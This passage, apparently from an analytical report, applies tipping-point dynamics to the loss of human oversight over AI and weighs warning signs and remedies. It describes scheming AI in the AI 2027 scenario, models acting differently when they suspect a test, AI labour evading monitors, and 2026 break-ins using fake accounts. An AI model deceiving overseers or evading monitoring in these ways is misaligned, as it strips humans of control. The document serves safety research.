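| Without noise | collapses at 0.53 | a rise to 0.41 causes collapse |
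| With noise | collapses at 0.43 on average | a rise to 0.39 causes collapse in 21% of runs |

Noise lowers the threshold most clearly in the slow case, where it has thousands of years to act on a weakening current. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe limit is a "probabilistic zone" rather than a line. Anyone who looked only at the noise-free threshold of 0.53 would seriously underestimate the risk.

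The closest result for AI comes from EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. When leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time, the share of simulations that stay below the 10 per cent high-risk line falls from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on how large the fluctuations are and how heavy their tails are. Good spells do not offset bad ones because they add little lasting safety, while the damage from a bad spell can be permanent.

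Combining routes does not always make tipping more likely. Ashwin and colleagues point out that a system can sometimes pass through a dangerous range of forcing too quickly to tip. They sketch a case in which slow and fast changes both cause tipping but intermediate speeds are safe. If oversight worked this way, slowing AI down would help or harm depending on its current speed. The running example has no such range of safe intermediate speeds, and it is hard to say whether oversight does.

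### Are the routes distinct at all?

The three-way classification might seem artificial if the causes mix this thoroughly. The most serious objection is that, with steady growth, the agency's rate-induced failure at $r = s$ becomes an ordinary fold when we measure the gap instead of the level. Changing coordinates doesn't change the system itself, so a real distinction between types of tipping should not depend on which coordinates we use.

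One reply is that this simple change of coordinates exists only when growth is steady, not when it speeds up and slows down. But Ashwin and colleagues note that even then, the critical rate may correspond to a bifurcation of a larger system that includes the forcing as a variable. At the critical rate, the path that leaves the old equilibrium runs exactly into the new boundary. Quite possibly, every critical rate is a bifurcation of some system.

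Noise-induced and rate-induced tipping are also hard to separate. Hastings and colleagues consider a strict separation "hardly possible" when random disturbances are strongly correlated over time. Suppose a run of unexpected breakthroughs speeds AI up for three years. A modeller could treat this as one long random fluctuation or as a rapid change in the forcing, and the equations would not determine which is correct. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* describes a laboratory combustor in which a bifurcation, turbulent noise and a rate-dependent delay acted together.

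A better reply is to drop the claim that the types are built into the equations and to distinguish the routes by what people would have to change to prevent the loss. No change of coordinates affects that. Whether one plots the gap or the level, an agency that fails at $r = 1.2$ would have survived the same rise in capability at $r = 0.8$. An agency whose inspectors lose their skills at a certain level of capability would fail at either speed. Decision-makers need to know these facts about what happens under different policies.

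### Which change would have prevented the loss?

To attribute a loss of control, an analyst can rerun the scenario three times, in a model or at least on paper, with one change each time:

1. Remove the shock and leave everything else as it was.
2. Slow the change in the forcing, but let it reach the same final level.
3. Freeze the forcing at its starting level.

Freezing AI capability stops its growth, so it prevents loss of control caused by the speed of growth as well as loss caused by the level of capability. The success of a freeze is evidence of a capability threshold only if slower growth would not have prevented the loss too.

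| Removing the shock prevents the loss | Slowing the change prevents it | Freezing the level prevents it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | a threshold |
| no | yes | yes | a critical rate |
| yes | no | no | a shock |
| yes | no | yes | a shock to a system weakened by the level of the forcing |
| yes | yes | yes | a shock to a system weakened by the speed of change |
| no | no | no | the system started beyond the boundary, or the description leaves out a cause |

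In the running example, let $s = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, and let an incident suddenly widen the gap by 1.5. The agency loses control because the smallest fatal shock is 1.41. It would have kept control without the incident. It would also have kept control despite the incident if AI had been growing at $r = 0.25$, where the smallest fatal shock is 1.73, or not growing at all. Any of these three changes would have prevented the loss of control, and there is no further fact about which cause was the real one.

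When small disturbances keep arriving, the analyst has to compare probabilities. In the first table, stopping growth cuts the chance of escape within 100 units of time from 81 to 2 per cent, a reduction of about 98 per cent. Removing the disturbances eliminates the risk entirely. The two reductions add up to nearly 200 per cent because almost every loss needed both causes, so the losses can't be divided into a share caused by speed and a share caused by noise.

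The answers also depend on how big each change is. "Slower" might mean a tenth slower or ten times slower, and only the second may be enough. An analyst should state the changes used and choose ones that somebody could make. Removing the shock can even make the outcome worse, as the result on nerve cells suggests. For example, if a frightening incident in year two gets an agency the budget that saves it in year five, a history without the incident could end worse.

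### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, from an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, a distrustful public resists efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The state variable here is the resilience of society as a whole. Control over AI is only part of that,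 though a society in this condition could hardly direct or correct its AI systems.

Kasirzadeh's account leaves unclear whether removing the cyberattack would have prevented the collapse. She calls the attack "the tipping point", which suggests a shock, but she also describes it as the culmination of escalating threats, so another attack might have followed within months. Her account fits a valley that has become very shallow. In the running example, when $s - r$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the smallest fatal shock falls from 2 to 0.63, so some shocks that were harmless at the start become fatal. She also mentions critical thresholds, and her diagram shows the accumulating disruption crossing one. If that threshold is a fold, society would have collapsed later even without an attack.

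In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI spreads too fast for workers to move into new occupations, and a slower spread would have helped with that. But the promised new jobs never appear because AI systems also take over their own maintenance, and political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes block an adequate basic income. More time alone would fix neither of these two problems.

Freezing AI at its 2025 level would probably have prevented the collapse, so the scenario most likely belongs in one of the last two "yes" rows of the table or in the threshold row. The choice depends on whether the weakened society of 2040 could still recover from small crises, and whether it would have regained its strength if AI had stopped advancing for a decade. Kasirzadeh answers neither question in the paper and says that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedbacks. Her distinction between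 decisive and accumulative risk does not identify the type of tipping either, because it concerns the number of causes and how they spread, and accumulated harms can end in any of the three types.

### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, the American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival to automate AI research. Each generation of its AI helps to build and supervise the next. Agent-3 is honest only about things that training can check, but it is not an adversary of its developers. Its successor, Agent-4, works against them and plans to make the next system loyal to Agent-4. EleutherAI estimates that the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 multiplies effective AI labour by about seven in four to six months. During that time, Agent-4's internal language becomes as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

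EleutherAI models this story as a sudden jump in leakage, although it sounds like a clear case of change outrunning oversight. The model otherwise holds leakage constant at a central value of 0.062. To reproduce the story, EleutherAI raises it to 0.9 just as Agent-4 arrives, and uncooperative AI then takes over almost completely.

On that reading, *AI 2027* is a threshold scenario. When human labour is diluted to a negligible share and the model's other central values are unchanged, the lower stable state disappears once leakage passes about 0.08, and 0.9 is about eleven times that. That state would still disappear if leakage took ten years to reach 0.9 instead of a few months, so a slower rise would only postpone the takeover.

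The model's verdict was almost built in, because its measure of time leaves out the calendar pace of AI progress. Yet EleutherAI relies on that pace to explain the scenario's recovery. Holding uncooperative labour to just over 10 per cent at a leakage of 0.9 requires monitoring and repair to be about thirty times more effective. EleutherAI finds this plausible because the scenario slows AI progress about tenfold and raises safety investment about tenfold, which diminishing returns reduce to a roughly threefold gain. But a tenfold slowdown makes monitoring and repair ten times more effective, relative to AI growth, only if they run on calendar time. If they do, the speed of AI progress also mattered on the way into the disaster. EleutherAI acknowledges that the match is fragile and that a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would give very different results.

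The story does not settle which type of tipping occurs. It gives two reasons why Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4: Agent-3 cannot tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up performance for safety. More time might fix the first problem, unless Agent-3 would be unable to judge a system like Agent-4 however slowly development went. The second is a choice that the race makes more tempting.

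OpenBrain slows down and regains control in the recovery, but this doesn't isolate the effect of speed because several things change at once. The company returns to an AI design whose reasoning people can read, which cuts the speedup in AI research from 70-fold to 20-fold. It also multiplies its human safety expertise by five and devotes three months mainly to safety. Any of these changes might have been enough. Testing speed alone would require a third version in which OpenBrain builds the same unreadable Agent-4 with the same staff and priorities, but takes five years. If OpenBrain keeps control in that version, the original failure was rate-induced. If Agent-4 still deceives everyone, only a different design or a lower level of capability would have helped.

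### When losing control speeds AI up

Control over AI can also slow its growth, although the discussion so far has treated that growth as independent of control. Developers discard work that their monitors flag, hold back systems that fail tests, and choose designs that are easier to inspect. If those restraints weaken, AI may advance faster.

Estimates of the effect differ widely. In EleutherAI's central case, discarding flagged work lowers the production of new AI labour by about 4 per cent, so a complete loss of control would barely speed up that production. In the recovery in *AI 2027*, just returning to the readable design makes AI research 3.5 times slower.

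The running example can include this feedback. Let AI grow at speed $r_0$ while oversight is at its equilibrium gap $g_0 = -\sqrt{s-r_0}$, and faster by $k$ for each unit by which the gap rises above that:

$$r = r_0 + k\,(g - g_0).$$

The equilibrium stays in place, but the boundary moves from $\sqrt{s-r_0}$ to $\sqrt{s-r_0} - k$, so the smallest fatal shock shrinks by $k$. With $s = 1$, $r_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 0.2$, that shock falls from 1.41 to 1.21, and at a noise level of 0.6 the mean escape time falls from about 61 to about 27. If $k$ exceeds 1.41, the equilibrium becomes unstable and the smallest slip starts a runaway. An analyst who measured AI's growth speed while oversight was working well would find $r_0 = 0.5$ whatever the value of $k$.

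The feedback could also have the opposite sign. Developers may slow down after an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and an AI system that pursues its own ends may do worse research for its developers. A negative $k$ moves the boundary further away and makes oversight safer.

If control affects how fast AI grows, an acceleration shortly before a loss of control may be a symptom of that loss. Simply assuming slower growth then gives the wrong answer to the second question in the procedure, because it also removes part of the decline in control. The analyst has to specify an outside cause of slower growth, such as a limit on computing power, and then let the growth speed respond to the state of oversight.

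## What warning each route gives

The best-known warning of tipping is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. It can reveal a threshold that conditions are approaching slowly. It does not warn of outside shocks, and it tends to come late before a burst of rapid change.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

In the running example, suppose a minor incident moves the gap a small distance $u$ away from its equilibrium at $-\sqrt{s-r}$. Putting $g = -\sqrt{s-r} + u$ into $dg/dt = g^2 - s + r$ and dropping the tiny $u^2$ term gives

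$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2\sqrt{s-r}\;u.$$

The setback therefore fades at a *recovery rate* of $k = 2\sqrt{s-r}$, which falls to zero as $s$ falls towards $r$. In the landscape picture, the valley floor gets flatter, so the ball rolls back more slowly.

Real disturbances rarely come one at a time. When recovery is slow, new ones arrive before the old ones have faded, and their effects pile up. The state then strays further from its equilibrium, which raises its *variance*, and each reading resembles the previous one more closely, which raises its *autocorrelation*. For weak noise of size $\sigma$ and readings taken a time $\Delta$ apart,

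$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-k\Delta}.$$

| $s - r$ | Recovery time $1/k$ | Variance, relative to the first row | Autocorrelation of readings 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.82 |

Slow recovery also indicates vulnerability to shocks. In this example the smallest fatal shock is $2\sqrt{s-r}$, which equals the recovery rate, so an agency that takes twice as long to recover can survive only half as large a shock. The exact match is specific to this equation, but near any fold the boundary gets closer to the equilibrium as recovery slows.

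The method needs conditions that change little during one recovery time and a state that is measured the same way throughout. Most data on AI consist largely of trend, and analysts have to remove any trend first because it hides the fluctuations, as *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) points out.

The record also has to be long. An estimate of variance from $n$ independent readings is typically wrong by a fraction $\sqrt{2/n}$, and $n$ is roughly the length of the record divided by the recovery time. If known misbehaviour in AI models halves in about four months, the recovery time is nearly six months. Estimating the variance to within 20 per cent would take 50 recovery times, or about 24 years, and conditions would have to stay nearly constant throughout. Tracking 50 unrelated kinds of fault for six months would in principle be as precise,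 but faults in AI systems often share causes.

### Shocks and false alarms

Greenland ice cores record abrupt warmings during the last ice age, the Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, looked for slowing down before them. They first simulated a system with two stable states, once with a slowly approaching fold and once with constant conditions and stronger noise. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump in the first case but not in the second. In the ice-core data, neither rose significantly before any of the warmings. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that noise had caused the warmings, and that hopes of predicting such shifts "might be wishful thinking".

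The missing signal is good evidence against a slow approach to a fold, but either a shock or a rapid change in conditions could explain it. However, the waiting times between the warmings fit a process without memory, as noise-induced tipping would produce.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also insist that variance and autocorrelation must rise together before a fold. The variance times the recovery rate equals $\sigma^2/2$, which is constant if the noise is. Autocorrelation could therefore rise alone before a fold only if the noise weakened at just the pace needed to hold the variance steady. Rising variance alone suggests that the disturbances are growing but recovery has not slowed. For the inspection agency, this would mean worse incidents with no loss of competence, and the danger would be a shock.

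Searching only past disasters for warning signs makes the signs look more reliable than they are. Ritchie and Sieber point out that studying only systems that tipped selects the data by outcome. They cite simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped purely by chance showed an excess of false warnings. The running example suggests why. At any gap $g$ below zero, small differences fade at a rate of $-2g$, so a chance drift from $-1$ to $-0.3$ cuts that rate from 2 to 0.6. A history that ends in chance tipping always contains such a drift, which looks like critical slowing down even though the equilibrium never changed. A proper test of the signs would also include agencies that kept control.

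Warnings can also fail to appear. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested both signals on a cloud-cover system with five variables. Autocorrelation showed no upward trend in any of them, and variance rose in only one.

### Warnings of change that is too fast

The recovery rate $2\sqrt{s-r}$ falls just as much when $r$ rises as when $s$ falls. If AI growth speeds up gradually over many recovery times, the agency's recovery slows and both signals rise, as they would before a capability threshold. An observer can then tell from the signals that the margin is shrinking, but not whether the cause is the level of AI capability or the speed of its growth.

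A burst of growth is harder to detect. In *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2015) studied the running example with weak noise and the same S-shaped rise that Slyman and Jones later used, at 94 per cent of the critical rate. Halfway through the rise, when growth was fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to increase. Variance rose noticeably only after that. Both signals came before tipping, which was most likely about 1.5 units of time after the midpoint. By that point, however, more than 99 per cent of the rise was over, so slowing AI down would have achieved almost nothing.

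Even this overstates what an agency would see. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the signals from all the histories that noise could produce, but an agency would observe only one. Tipping is likely to come three ordinary recovery times after the midpoint, which is far too short a period to estimate a variance.

Results from other systems are mixed. In a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* reports a clear increase in both signals before rate-induced tipping. This result comes from one simulated series in which the noise was deliberately kept low.

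Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, ran a larger test on three model systems: the running example's equation with a moving equilibrium, an oscillating system whose cycle shifts, and a model of peat soil. They ran the first system 300,000 times with the same forcing and different noise, and about 37 per cent of the runs tipped. They compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not. Autocorrelation was the same in both groups, and variance rose in both.

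So the usual signals could not identify which runs would tip, but policy does not require that level of precision. All the runs faced the same dangerous burst of growth, and a signal that rose in all of them could still have shown that tipping had become more likely.

Huang and colleagues next trained neural networks to distinguish runs that tipped from safe runs. For the first system, the success rate rose from 60 per cent at 100 time steps before tipping to 95 per cent at 10 steps before, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a run left the range of nearly all the safe runs, caught fewer than 20 per cent of the tipping runs over the same period, though it would have raised very few false alarms. The networks' output differed measurably between the two groups up to 290 steps before tipping in the first system, 130 in the oscillating one and 1,000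 in the peat model.

These results show that the data contain information that can help predict tipping, but nobody could apply the method to AI oversight today. The networks learned from tens of thousands of runs of the same system, and oversight has no such archive. Each network also works only at one fixed time before tipping, and a forecaster would not know when that time had come. Accuracy measured on equal numbers of runs that tip and runs that don't also overstates how reliable the alarms would be if tipping were rare. If only one run in twenty tips, a test that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly will be wrong in half of its alarms.

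The networks relied mainly on the most recent states, and Huang and colleagues suspect the networks were detecting the system's distance from its equilibrium. So when change is rapid, how far oversight has fallen behind may be a better warning than how much it fluctuates.

| What is happening | Recovery time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a threshold | lengthens | rises | rises |
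| Growth in AI speeds up gradually | lengthens | rises | rises |
| A single outside shock | no change | no change | no change |
| Disturbances get bigger | no change | rises | no change |
| A short burst of rapid growth | little sign until late | rises late | rises late |

### Records that could reveal slowing down in AI oversight

The most direct record is how long developers take to correct a known fault. The five Anthropic safety reports behind the four-month average imply half-lives between about 2.5 and 4.5 months. A real slowdown in correction would have to be distinguishable from that variation.

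A laboratory might fix each fault as quickly as before while new faults appear more often, so that the overall rate of misbehaviour in its AI systems takes longer to fall after each bad release. Analysts should therefore record how long the overall rate takes to return to normal as well as how long each repair takes.

Repeat incidents are useful because they show that a repair failed. But counts of incidents depend on how hard people look. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted attempts by models to cheat in its tests, it treated its count as a lower bound because its monitor could miss some. Counts for recent months also tend to be too low because some incidents are found late. Anthropic, for example, found one of its 2026 break-ins seven months late.

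Better detection can cause the opposite error. EleutherAI found that when Anthropic re-examined the same models with newer audits, their measured misbehaviour tended to rise. EleutherAI proposes running old and new audits on both old and new models. This would show whether behaviour changes between models given the same audit, and how much earlier audits of each model missed. If new audits eventually stopped finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers could estimate its true rate. They would have to preserve the old models, the audits and a sample of the models' work, and they would get the estimate late.

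The third record is what people can still do without AI. Here the obvious test, measuring skill at regular intervals, could miss the danger completely, because a fully skilled population in Park, Kim and Han's model keeps its skill right up to the threshold. What changes is how quickly people return to their old habits. Near full skill, the model's equation for delegation $D$ at AI capability $K$ reduces to

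$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx -\gamma(1-K)\,D,$$

so a small rise in delegation fades ten times more slowly at $K = 0.95$ than at $K = 0.5$. An agency could test for this after a busy period in which inspectors leaned heavily on AI, by measuring how long they take to resume doing the checks themselves.

### EleutherAI's simulated warning

Researchers can use a model of a particular system to find possible warning signs that do not depend on critical slowing down. EleutherAI tested one in its model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. It compared the misbehaviour that developers observe with today's level, about 2.5 per cent. A simulated world "ends well" if the uncooperative share stays below 10 per cent in the long run, as it does in 35 per cent of the sampled worlds.

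| Observed misbehaviour | Worlds that end well, read when AI labour equals human labour | Read when AI labour is five times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 60% | 79% |
| Above today's level | 29% | 22% |

The reading is informative but produces many false alarms. These percentages average 35 only if about a fifth of the worlds have the favourable reading when AI labour equals human labour. The reading at that point is therefore a false alarm in roughly two-thirds of the worlds that end well, and the later reading is still a false alarm in about half of them.

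Waiting for the better reading delays the warning. At EleutherAI's central growth rate, AI labour takes nearly a year to go from equalling human labour to five times as much, and by then many of the fastest failures in the simulations have already passed 20 per cent.

A warning is possible because new uncooperative AI labour has to operate for a while before it can develop methods of evasion, and at first those methods make detection only slightly harder than growing automation already does. A sudden rise in misbehaviour therefore leaves a visible hump in the observed rate before detection deteriorates, but a smooth rise may not. To illustrate this, EleutherAI constructed a hypothetical world in which nearly 40 per cent of AI labour is already uncooperative but monitors catch only about 7 per cent of it, so the observed rate matches today's. It considers such poor detection implausible.

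A clean record is never proof of safety, because for every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly and whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. High observed misbehaviour can be conclusive, since an observed rate of 20 per cent means the true rate is above 10 per cent. By the time AI labour equals human labour, about a third of the sampled paths differ from every good path by more than one percentage point of observed misbehaviour.

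This test predicts a high level of misbehaviour, whether or not the system tips. The percentages also depend on the ranges EleutherAI chose for its uncertain quantities, so they are better as evidence that such a warning could exist than as estimates of its reliability.

### Two lists of indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list possible signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. It names seven indicators of loss of control and grades the evidence from level 0, with no sign anywhere, to level 5, at which control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrections no longer work. Bollinger and colleagues list twelve traces that outsiders could look for, mostly in public sources, and rate each for feasibility and value. Neither list sorts its entries by type of tipping, but most can be matched to a route:

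| Indicator or trace | List | Route it could help detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition | Institute | shock |
| Goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations) | Institute | shock; speed, if failures rise with the pace of new uses |
| Model and behaviour drift | Institute | threshold, if repairs take longer each time |
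| User reports of manipulative or disobedient AI; work far beyond what a task needs; concealed capabilities; odd decision chains; activity at an inhuman pace | Bollinger | shock |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models; unexpected connections or copies; technical fingerprints of AI agents | Bollinger | shock |
| Weak security at suppliers | Bollinger | shock with a shared cause |
| Procurement, budgets and regulatory filings that show institutions drifting | Bollinger | threshold; speed, if dated |
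| Public code repositories and unapproved AI use | Bollinger | threshold or speed, through how fast use spreads |
| Incident databases | Bollinger | threshold, through repeats and recovery times; size of shocks |

Most entries concern detecting an AI system that is about to cause a shock or has begun to. The state of oversight shows no sign of a shock before it arrives, so any warning has to come from the shock's source. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that what institutions experience as an outside shock often grows out of tensions within human systems. If so, those tensions may be detectable before the shock.

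Finding the source does not show how large a shock oversight could survive. Most of the Institute's levels do not show this either, because they measure incidents and harm. Only level 5 depends on whether corrections still work, and by then the warning is too late. The levels also overlap. The 2026 break-ins happened during evaluations, which suggests level 1, but they harmed outside companies, and measurable harm is a mark of level 4.

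According to the Institute, all seven of its indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. Their presence can therefore no longer serve as a warning, but their frequency and the time people take to correct them could.

The threshold route depends more on people than on AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues say that detecting a gradual handover of authority requires watching how people respond to an agent as well as what it does, and that no existing technical framework covers this. Procurement records are a start, though Bollinger and colleagues rate them as highly feasible to collect but of only medium value. The most useful measurement for the speed route, which neither list includes, is how long overseers take to become able to check each new generation of AI, and whether that delay is growing.

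### Models that treat the situation as a test

Several of these records depend on AI systems behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

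One difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators inspected the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and, in 43 per cent of transcripts, linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent.

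An increase of this size could make misbehaviour appear to fall when it has not. Suppose, as an extreme case, that models never misbehave when they treat a situation as a test. If the share of situations they treat as tests rises from 32 to 43 per cent, measured misbehaviour falls by 16 per cent with no change in how the models behave in real use.

The bias could also go the other way. In the 2026 break-ins, models seem to have been more reckless because they believed the targets were simulated. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but hardly estimates the size or direction of its effect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a recreated incident, but they disagree on whether better training or awareness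 of the test explains the improvement.

This bias appears to be changing, whereas a constant one would do little harm to a search for trends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Such a change could happen without any slowing down beforehand.

Records of human performance are less exposed to this problem. If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, that does not directly affect how well inspectors work without AI or how soon they resume checks they had delegated. An agency that can keep only a few long records should include some that measure its own staff's performance.

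## Choosing a response that fits the route

A response can fail because it acts on the wrong quantity. In the running example, $dg/dt = g^2 - s + r$, each response changes something different:

| Route | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ($s = 1 - 0.01c$, $r = 0.5$) | Cap capability at 40 | $s$ never falls below 0.6, and control disappears only at 0.5 |
| Threshold (same values) | Training that halves the loss of skill | Critical capability rises from 50 to 100 |
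| Shock ($s = 1$, $r = 0.5$) | Containment that halves every incident | An incident that would have widened the gap by up to 2.8 becomes survivable, instead of 1.41 |
| Shock (100 deployments that can all fail together) | Separation into ten groups that cannot fail together | The worst joint failure widens the gap by 0.4 instead of 4 |
| Rate (a burst at $r = 2$, $s = 1$) | Growth 20% slower | Largest safe rise in capability goes from 3.14 to 3.77 |
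| Rate (same values) | Institutions 20% faster | Largest safe rise goes from 3.14 to 3.96 |

Spare capacity also helps against shocks, but surviving large ones takes a lot of it. The smallest fatal shock is $2\sqrt{s-r}$, so surviving a shock twice as large takes four times the margin $s-r$. With $r = 0.5$, the agency would have to raise $s$ from 1 to 2.5 to protect as well as containment that halves every incident.

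### Practice without AI

Park, Kim and Han tested the upkeep of skill in their simulated population, with AI capability at 0.9. They required people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI and measured skill on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Skill after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| no requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

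Requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks unaided raises skill by 92 per cent, but only to 0.305, which is less than a third of full skill. The simulated people started at about 80 per cent, so *The enrichment paradox* goes too far in claiming that the requirement preserves the majority of human capability. They kept more than half of full skill only when they did 40 per cent of their tasks unaided.

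AI failures have much the same effect on skill as required practice. Skill rose 2.7-fold, from 0.127 to 0.346, when AI failed a quarter of the time, and a 20 per cent practice requirement raises it 2.4-fold from the same baseline. The gain from practice looks much smaller against the baseline of the practice simulations, which already includes AI failures in 5 per cent of steps. With those failures, the requirement leaves people without AI about 24 per cent of the time. Planned practice is the better choice because an agency can decide when it happens.

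The amount of practice people need depends on how many tasks AI can do. With the paper's baseline rates, people can rebuild skill from a low level only if they do more than 37.5 per cent of tasks themselves. AI in the simulation can do only 70 per cent of tasks, so a 20 per cent practice requirement guarantees that people do at least 44 per cent of all tasks unaided, which may be why the requirement works there. If AI could do everything and people delegated all they were allowed to, the same requirement would guarantee only 20 per cent, and skill would eventually fall to about 1 per cent. An agency that sets a practice quota would therefore have to raise it as AI became able to do more tasks.

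### Monitoring and repair

In the central path of EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share of AI labour is held near 25 per cent. Monitoring about three times as much would keep it below 10 per cent, as would repairing known faults about six times as fast. Either change alone is enough.

Monitoring achieves more than faster repair because developers can only repair faults that somebody has found. Even extremely fast repair leaves the uncooperative share near 8 per cent.

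Improving only the human work makes no difference in the long run. EleutherAI varied the share of misbehaviour at the start, the rate at which human developers accidentally build misbehaviour into AI, and human skill at monitoring. The path always converged to the same end point, because AI labour eventually far exceeds human labour. For the agency, this suggests that extra inspectors help most if they improve the automated checks that will still be in use when inspectors do only a small share of the work.

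These multipliers depend on the 25 per cent figure, so they are at least as uncertain. The model also assumes that corrections never affect well-behaved AI by mistake, so it leaves out one of the main drawbacks of heavier monitoring.

Slower AI growth does not change where the model ends up, because monitoring and repair slow down with it. If monitoring and repair ran at human speed while evasion still kept pace with AI labour, cutting that labour's growth rate to a third would help at least as much as tripling the monitoring.

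### Responses that conflict

Companies can still race to reach a cap on capability. Suppose a government caps AI at 3 units above today's level, with $s = 1$ and oversight starting at rest. The agency keeps control if AI covers those 3 units more slowly than about 2.16 per unit of time. At a speed of 5, the agency passes the point of no return when AI has advanced 2.3 units, before it reaches the cap. Only a cap less than 2 units away keeps the agency in control however fast AI advances.

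A slowdown can prolong exposure to shocks from systems already in use. Suppose such shocks arrive at a steady rate, and the chance that one exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size. A rise of 10 units at speed $r$ takes $10/r$ units of time, and the share of shocks that are fatal is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-r}$. The expected number of fatal shocks on the way is therefore proportional to

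$$\frac{1}{r\sqrt{1-r}},$$

which is smallest at $r = 2/3$. At $r = 0.1$, it is four times as high. Against a stream of small disturbances, by contrast, a speed near 0.1 was the safest.

This is an argument against slowing down only if the danger ends when AI reaches the higher level, for example because better AI repairs the flaws in older systems. If shocks keep coming at the same rate afterwards, the agency faces as many per decade whether AI grows quickly or slowly, but fewer of them are fatal when growth is slow.

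Drills that preserve skill are disturbances too, because cases pile up and the gap widens while inspectors practise without AI. For an agency with $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, the smallest fatal shock is 0.63. If regular drills raise $s$ to 0.7, that shock rises to 0.89. A drill that sets the agency back by 0.2 then leaves it able to absorb 0.69 even at the worst moment, which is still more than 0.63. A drill that sets it back by 0.3 leaves 0.59, so during the drill the agency is slightly more vulnerable than it would be with no drills at all.

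The agency can reduce this conflict by drilling one team at a time and starting while its margin is still large. Each drill also gives a direct measurement of recovery time, which is how long inspectors take to clear the backlog.

### Passing a critical level and coming back

A limit may come too late, after conditions have already passed the critical level. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive how long a system can stay beyond a fold and still return. If $R$ is the largest excess over the critical level and $t$ the time spent above it, the system avoids tipping when

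$$d\,R\,t^2 \le 16.$$

The factor $d$ describes the system and equals the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the critical level, both measured just below that level.

In the running example, the recovery rate is $2\sqrt{s-r}$ and the distance is $s-r$, so $d = 4$ and the condition becomes $t \le 2/\sqrt{R}$. Suppose $r = 0.5$ and $s$ dips smoothly to 0.4, which is 0.1 beyond the critical level. The agency keeps control if $s$ is back above 0.5 within 6.3 units of time. If $s$ dips to 0.1, which is four times as far beyond the critical level, the agency has half as much time to bring it back.

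Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber checked the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The critical reflectivity is about 0.53. The monsoon recovered after an excess of 0.02 that lasted 11 units of time, but not after an excess of 0.03 that lasted 13.3.

The rule can also be stated in terms of recovery time. If a system's recovery time is measured at some distance below the critical level, the system can exceed that level by the same distance for up to four recovery times without tipping. For an agency that takes six months to recover from small setbacks, that would be about two years. Nobody can use this rule for AI oversight yet, because it requires knowing where the critical level is.

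The rule holds for slow changes and small excesses. For larger excesses, *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the permitted time shrinks faster than the rule predicts. For the bursts of growth in the running example, raising the growth rate from 2 to 5 quadruples its excess over $s$ from 1 to 4, but the time to the point of no return falls by a factor of 3.4 instead of the predicted 2. Random disturbances make the limit even less precise.

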